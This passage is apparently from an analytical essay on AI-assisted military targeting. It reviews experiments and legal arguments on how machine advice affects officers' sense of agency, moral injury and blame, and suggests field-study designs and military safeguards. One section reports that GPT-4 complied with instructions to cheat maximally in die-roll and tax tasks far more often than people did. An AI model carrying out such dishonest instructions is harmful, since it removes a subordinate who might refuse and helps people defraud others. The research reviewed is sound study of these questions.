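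Religious commentators disagree about whether operators' distance from battlefield acts is moral as well as physical. Clarke (2026), in *Archbishop Broglio warns U.S. soldiers are increasingly at risk of ‘moral injury’*, writes that moral injury is a growing concern for Timothy Broglio, the Catholic archbishop for the US military, as operators increasingly manage battlefield acts at a "physical and moral distance". An opinion article on Navy chaplains in the National Catholic Reporter argues that the distance autonomous systems create is "physical, not moral", because a human being is still responsible for the decision. The opinion article may be right about who is responsible, but an officer who is responsible for a decision may not feel responsible for it.

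Some academic work makes similar forecasts. Sixta Rinehart suggests that AI-assisted decisions may contribute to moral injury by placing operators in ethically problematic situations. *Conscientious Centaurs*, a theoretical article, proposes that people who work in teams with machines can become morally "enmeshed" with the machines, and that this may expose people to new kinds of moral injury.

An officer could feel like a spectator when approving a strike and be ashamed of it a year later. These forecasts may therefore be compatible with the idea that AI weakens the sense of agency, even though people who feel little ownership of a death might be expected to feel little guilt. An officer could also feel responsible at the time and have little distress later. Sixta Rinehart cites the philosopher Adam Henschke, who distinguishes the trauma of acting against one's morals from a gradual hardening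 of moral character. If few officers who approve AI-nominated targets report distress, it could therefore be because they felt no part in the deaths, thought the deaths justified, or had stopped caring.

### How far to trust these accounts

Campo's interviewees were volunteers rather than a random sample, though he mostly interviewed whoever could leave work for an hour. He could not interview people whom the Air Force had removed from flying because of psychological trauma. A psychologist at one base estimated that there had been fewer than ten such cases in four years, so their absence probably didn't change his percentages much.

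Selection bias is a bigger problem with the six Israeli officers, because they chose to speak to journalists. Colleagues untroubled by the work had less reason to do so, so the six may have felt more responsible than most officers, or been angrier at the army.

Anonymity lets people admit to things that could end their careers, but it prevents outsiders from checking what they did and how often. Campo promised anonymity, but people may still have felt pressure because he was a senior officer and a former squadron commander. All 111 people told him that their work was not like a video game. They may well have been right, but they had heard that comparison for years and also had their professional pride to defend.

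In these cases, memory is less reliable for feelings than for facts. Drone crews could replay recordings of their strikes as often as they liked, which helped them remember what happened, but each viewing may have changed how they remembered feeling at the time. The Israeli officers spoke to Abraham within about six months of the start of the war, so they had less time to forget what they had done or come to terms with it.

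Motives are harder to allow for. An officer may say that the machine made the decisions to excuse himself, to accuse the army, or both, and either motive would lead him to understate his own part. Guilt could lead him to overstate it, and the military has its own reasons to stress how carefully its officers check the machine's suggestions.

Testimony also lacks the cadet experiments' comparison of the same person deciding with more and with less help. An officer may remember approving targets before the software arrived, but the war, the rules and the number of targets have usually changed too.

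### What a field study would need to record

A useful study would begin with a log of every target nomination, recording whether software or an analyst proposed the target, what evidence the officer opened, how long the check took, and whether the officer approved the target, rejected it or asked for more information. The log would also include any instruction to approve targets faster. It would cover rejected targets because officers may feel more ownership of a refusal than of an approval.

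Soon after a decision, and before anyone knew the result, the officer would separately rate how much control they had over the decision, how far they had caused any death that followed, and how responsible they felt. The researchers would ask again once the officer had learned the outcome, and would measure guilt and moral injury months later. Asking about every decision could change how carefully officers work, so the researchers should ask about a random sample.

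The main comparison would be between targets that software proposed and targets that analysts proposed, for the same officer. The cases would have to be equally difficult. Suppose an officer's felt responsibility is 80 out of 100 for hard cases and 60 for easy ones, whoever proposed the target. If three quarters of the analysts' proposals are hard but only a quarter of the software's are, the averages will be:

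analysts' proposals: 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75

software's proposals: 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 60 = 65

The software would appear to reduce felt responsibility by 10 points even though it had no effect. Researchers could correct for this by having independent reviewers grade how difficult each case was. They could not ethically assign weaker checks to real strikes at random, so they would have to run such randomised comparisons in exercises.

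The officers would also need to trust the researchers. Officers who think a prosecutor or commander might read their ratings will adjust their answers. An independent team would have to store the ratings separately from names and tell officers whether a court could still demand the ratings. The team should invite every officer in a unit who approves targets and report how many declined, because the officers least willing to talk about responsibility may feel it the most or the least.

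## Whether a weaker feeling of authorship changes conduct or responsibility

Critics of AI targeting fear that officers who feel less like the authors of a death will do less to prevent a wrongful one. Their argument has three steps:

1. Advice from a machine weakens an officer's feeling of having caused the resulting deaths.
2. An officer who has less of this feeling takes less care, feels less guilt or holds back less often.
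3. More wrongful killing follows.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that AI can work as a "moral car wash" that lets leaders experience violence as technically authorised instead of personally owned. Filler adds that software breaks a lethal decision into small tasks, such as classifying data and scoring confidence, so everyone involved can think of themselves as a technician. Filler supports these claims with history and ethics, not experiments.

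The first step has some support, since felt responsibility fell in both Belgian strike simulations. The last step depends on how good the software is, because accurate advice could save more civilians than reduced care would harm. Filler accepts this and argues that refusing to use AI can also be wrong if using it would have reduced civilian harm. The remaining step is the claim that a weaker feeling of authorship changes how people behave.

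In *Obedience and control*, the legal philosopher Brigaglia (2026) finds the claim that a weaker feeling of agency changes conduct implicit in Caspar and colleagues' experiments on orders, and suggests a mechanism. Binding may serve as a signal to the brain that an action is under the person's own control. Without that signal, people might find it harder to check their actions against their values, or to stop if the two conflict. Brigaglia offers this as speculation, and it assumes that binding is a good measure of the feeling of agency.

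### Pain and guilt under orders

*Obeying orders reduces vicarious brain activation towards victims' pain* (2020) describes a brain-scanning version of the coercion experiment. Forty people took part in pairs, according to Lennon's *Obeying Orders Reduces Empathy-Related Brain Activity* (2020).

Agents rated the shocks as less painful when they followed orders than when they chose freely, even though they knew the shocks were equally strong. Under orders, brain regions that respond to other people's pain were less active, and a pattern of activity that the researchers associate with guilt was weaker. Agents also felt less responsible.

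The researchers suggest that the drop in empathy could be linked to the drop in felt responsibility and guilt. Their data fit this, but the orders could have caused each change separately. They did not measure binding, because the shock came between 2.5 and 6 seconds after the key press, too late for interval estimation.

A news item from the University of Amsterdam reports that agents gave more shocks under orders than when they chose freely. This is weak evidence that orders reduce restraint, because the experimenter decided how many shocks to order and people in these experiments hardly ever disobeyed.

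*The Psychologist* offers another explanation for the reduced empathy. Someone who disobeys an authority risks injury or a damaged career, so being able to reduce one's empathy in that situation could be useful. If this is right, the effect comes from the threat of punishment. Software cannot punish an officer who rejects its advice, but a commander who wants more targets can.

A later brain-scanning experiment by Caspar and colleagues fits less well with the idea that feeling responsible sustains empathy. Commanders felt much more responsible than intermediaries who passed on someone else's order, but empathy-related activity was equally low in both, and lower than in people who gave the shocks themselves. If felt responsibility drove the brain's response to pain, commanders should have shown a stronger response than intermediaries. Having someone else deliver the shock may have mattered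 more. The comparison is rough because only 23 people provided usable scans and the people who gave shocks themselves came from an earlier experiment. Still, the result raises the possibility that officers who approve strikes have a muted response to the victims however responsible they feel.

Orders don't remove people's reluctance to do harm. In the virtual experiment described in *Psychopathic traits mediate guilt-related anterior midcingulate activity under authority pressure*, participants took longer to follow harmful orders than neutral ones.

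### Who refuses an order

Refusing to give a shock is closer to the restraint critics have in mind than a brain scan or a pain rating. Tricoche and colleagues tested officer cadets and found a correlation of 0.43 between stronger binding and refusal when they used z-scores, which remove differences between people's averages. The correlation was 0.29 when they used the average error in milliseconds, which keeps those differences, and the Bayes factor of 1.7 barely favoured a real link over none.

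The equivalent correlation for the civilians in *When the brain says “No!”* was 0.24 and not significant. If both correlations are real, binding accounts for about 6% to 8% of the differences in how often people refused. The civilians who obeyed more orders to give shocks had clearly weaker binding (a correlation of 0.45), but that result also comes from z-scores.

Cadets' emotions were more closely related to their behaviour:

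| What cadets reported afterwards | Correlation with refusing to give shocks |
|---|---|
| Feeling responsible | 0.29 to 0.31 |
| Feeling bad | 0.47 to 0.59 |
| Feeling sorry | 0.54 to 0.65 |

Cadets who often refused orders also tended to give moral reasons for refusing. Moral reasons were also associated with refusal among the civilians, but none of the three feelings was. Sympathy for a victim may therefore restrain some people more than a feeling of authorship does, and a person can feel sorry for a victim without feeling responsible for the harm.

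These are all correlations, and people gave the ratings after they had obeyed or refused. *When the brain says “No!”* also cites an experiment in which researchers used a weak electric current to reduce activity in a brain area that helps people understand what others are thinking and feeling. Participants were then quicker to follow orders to harm an avatar. This is evidence that taking the victim's perspective makes people hesitate, but the researchers were not trying to change the sense of agency.

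### When the outcome matters morally

Moretto, Walsh and Haggard (2011), in *Experience of agency and sense of responsibility*, measured binding in a moral setting. Participants made simple movements within imagined scenarios, and the movements had unpredictable consequences that were either moral or economic. The perceived time of the consequence shifted further towards the movement in the moral scenarios than in the economic ones, and further when the consequence was severely bad than when it was moderately bad.

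Moretto and colleagues propose that a sense of agency may help people choose between right and wrong, either immediately or after they have learned the results of their actions. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it shows how outcomes affect binding, not how binding affects choices. If participants couldn't predict how severe a consequence would be, the extra binding for severe consequences must have arisen after they acted.

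People also need to find out about consequences to learn from them, and officers may never hear who died in a strike they approved. A moral setting does not always strengthen binding either. In the first Belgian strike simulation, binding was weakest when allies were at risk.

### Delegating to a machine and cheating

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, measured misconduct directly. In two of their experiments, participants saw ten die rolls and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some people reported the numbers themselves. Others had a simple program do it, which they instructed by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing a set of past reports to train it on, or setting a seven-point dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

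| Who reported the rolls, and on what instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| The program, following explicit rules | About 75% |
| The program, trained on chosen examples | About 50% |
| The program, set by a dial | About 15% |

Honesty was about the same whether the researchers made people delegate or let them choose to.

The figure for the dial is low partly because the researchers counted only one of the seven settings as honest, so someone who picked at random would have had an 86% chance of being counted as a cheat. But between a third and a half of the cheats chose the most dishonest setting, far more than random choice would produce. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead.

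The whole project comprised 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In it, co-author Zoe Rahwan says that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". This may be true, but Köbis and colleagues report no measure of the sense of agency. They did ask about moral emotions at the end of each study, and found no clear pattern. People who used the dial may have felt fully responsible for the result but found it easier to cheat when they didn't have to ask for it explicitly.

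How vague the instructions are also seems to matter more than whether a person or a machine receives them. In other experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a person and for a language model. In the die-roll task, they did not clearly ask the model to cheat more than the person. In a tax game, they intended to declare 82.9% of their income when instructing the model and 85.0% when instructing a person, a small but significant difference.

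When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible on the die rolls, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and people 42%, even though the people earned a bonus for complying. In the tax game, the figures were 61% and 26%. GPT-4 is an old model, and the rates for current ones may differ. But the result shows how delegating to AI can increase wrongdoing without changing anyone's feelings, since it can replace a human subordinate who might have refused.

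An officer who approves nominations differs from these participants because the officer receives the software's proposals and doesn't set its goals. The participants with the dial are more like a commander who decides how confident the software must be before it nominates someone.

| Research | Measure of agency or responsibility | Conduct or emotion | What the data show |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Obeying orders reduces vicarious brain activation towards victims' pain* | Felt responsibility | Pain ratings, brain activity | Orders reduced both |
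| Tricoche and colleagues | Binding, felt responsibility | Refusals | Correlations only |
| Moretto and colleagues | Binding | None | Worse outcomes increased binding |
| Köbis and colleagues | None | Cheating | Vaguer instructions increased cheating |

None of these researchers tested whether people behave worse when only their sense of agency changes. Such a test would have to keep the orders, the victim and the available information the same, which is difficult because most ways of weakening the sense of agency also reduce people's actual control.

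### Why a weak feeling of agency is not an excuse

Even if software does weaken officers' sense of agency and make them less careful as a result, they would not necessarily be less to blame. People can lose the feeling of control while still having control. In the experiments on orders, agents could always have pressed the other key. Also, if a weak sense of agency were an excuse, the officers who had grown most indifferent to killing would have the best excuse.

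Brigaglia accepts that the experiments might show that obedience makes orders harder to scrutinise. But they don't show that obedience makes scrutiny impossible, or so hard that the law would be unreasonable to demand it.

Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, an order from a government or a superior does not relieve a person of criminal responsibility unless three conditions all hold: the person was legally obliged to obey the order, the person did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the exception mainly matters for war crimes.

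None of these conditions concerns how the act felt. Officers also could not rely on Article 33 just because software had proposed a target, since a nomination is not an order from a superior. They might try to if a commander had ordered them to approve every name on a list. A court would then ask what they knew and how obvious it was that the order was unlawful. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name might honestly not have known that the person was a civilian. That lack of knowledge, which is different from a weaker feeling of agency, could matter a great deal in court.

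The treaty separately excuses people if a mental disease or defect has destroyed their capacity to control their conduct. Overestimating a delay by a few dozen milliseconds is far from such a loss of control.

### Blaming the people who give the orders

If people who obey feel less responsible, one response is to shift more of the blame to those who command them. Filler's principle that "responsibility follows authority" supports this, but Filler also warns that senior leaders can instead leave operators to take the blame by saying they themselves lacked knowledge or control. Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023) fear in *Who is controlling whom?* that people who supervise AI could become "moral scapegoats" for its mistakes.

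Under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court can already convict someone for ordering a crime. It can also convict a military commander who should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to stop or punish them. Filler gives an example of a stricter standard, in which a US Navy captain can lose her command if her ship negligently collides with another while she is asleep. But losing a command is not a criminal conviction, and a navy can reasonably demand more of its captains than a criminal court could.

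Blaming the commander more doesn't require blaming the officer less, since two people who commit a robbery together can both be fully guilty. Telling officers that their commander will take the blame could make them feel even less responsible.

There is still a good case for considering what people can experience and control. Frith notes in *Action agency and responsibility* (2014) that many legal systems hold people fully responsible only for actions they have freely chosen. Christen and colleagues imagine a terrorist's drone flying towards a stadium. A defence system proposes bringing it down in a park, on the basis that few people are there, and a hurried supervisor agrees. But a kindergarten is holding its garden party there, and many children die. People would probably blame the supervisor, who could hardly have known better than the system.

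The supervisor's excuse is a lack of time and information, which a court can investigate. Knowing how the decision felt would add little. Brigaglia suggests that a reduced sense of agency, alongside other evidence, might help identify people whose ability to judge an order was so impaired that they deserve a lighter punishment. No current measure of the sense of agency is precise enough to do this for an individual.

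### What militaries could do

*Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) describes the international principles on military AI as overlapping and non-binding, so militaries can choose how to keep officers careful. Little direct evidence supports any of these four proposals: making officers state their reasons, having them pause to reflect, training them in personal responsibility, and preserving their options.

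It is unclear whether anyone has tested the effect of making officers state their reasons for approving a target. The closest evidence comes from the die-roll experiments, where people who had to write explicit rules cheated much less than people who set a dial. Writing "this man is a commander because he visited this house twice" might likewise expose a weak case that would go unnoticed if the officer only clicked to approve. But people can invent reasons afterwards, as the American cadets who changed their moral answers on a robot's advice may have done, and an officer could paste in the same sentence every time. A reviewer would therefore have to check the stated reasons against the evidence the officer had opened.

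*A pause for reflection* has equally little direct support. In the second Belgian simulation, more time barely increased how responsible participants felt. Extra time is more likely to help if officers have something to examine, as the West Point cadets did when they resisted bad advice. A pause is also risky when friendly troops are under fire. Filler would put most of the checks earlier, in testing, legal review and limits on what a system may do, because stopping a fast operation at the last second may be impractical.

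*Training in personal responsibility* may help. Senior cadets differed from privates in the experiments on orders, though those comparisons can't show that training caused the difference. Brigaglia notes that armies want soldiers to carry out ordinary orders promptly but to stop and think when an order looks suspicious. The law's threshold of manifest criminality may be acceptable for deciding whom to punish, Brigaglia writes, but it is too low as a guide to when officials should question an order. Soldiers would need to recognise doubtful cases quickly, and Brigaglia thinks cognitive science could help work out how to teach this.

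Filler adds that commanders using AI should know where a system's training data are weak and when it tends to fail. He thinks a commander who can't explain this has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to the system. Such knowledge would at least give officers grounds for rejecting a nomination. The results from Tricoche and colleagues suggest some caution about training that hardens people emotionally, since the cadets who felt worst about the shocks refused the most.

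Keeping options open has the most experimental support, though mainly for its effect on how responsible people feel. In the delivery-drone experiment, people with at least two possible actions felt more responsible for a crash than people with one. Köbis and colleagues recommend always letting people do a task themselves instead of delegating it, and 74% of participants in their language-model studies said they would prefer to do so in future. When people had this option in the die-roll task, about half still delegated, and those who did were no more honest than people given no choice. The option can therefore reduce cheating only among people who do the task themselves.

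Christen and colleagues propose changing the order of decisions so that the person decides first and the AI then warns of a mistake or recommends something else. They argue for this partly because people find AI hard to supervise. In one of their experiments, people watched the start of simulated moon landings and predicted which would succeed. Their predictions were correct for 68% of landings by a human pilot and 58% of those by an AI.

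They did not test the new arrangement, and it might not be enough. In the simulated drone missions by Holbrook and colleagues, most people still changed their answers when the robot disagreed, even though they had answered first.

### Feeling in control without being in control

Any of these measures could make officers feel more in control without giving them more control, and an interface could do so especially easily. A satisfying click might be enough, much as a flash at each key press raised people's sense of agency over a circle that stopped by itself. A confidence figure that officers can't interpret might have the same effect.

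An officer who mistakenly feels in control may see no need to ask for more evidence. After a wrongful strike, the officer might also accept the blame for a mistake that the system gave them no real chance to prevent. To others, this would look like taking responsibility, and the people who designed the system or set its limits might escape scrutiny.

Researchers could detect the problem by measuring performance as well as the feeling of control. Suppose officers in an exercise review 100 nominations, ten of which contain an error that the available evidence would reveal. With the old screen, they rate their control at 60 out of 100 and catch four of the errors. With a new screen, they rate it at 80 but still catch four, so the new screen has improved only their feeling of control. The researchers would also need to count how many sound nominations the officers rejected, because someone who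 rejected everything would catch all ten errors.
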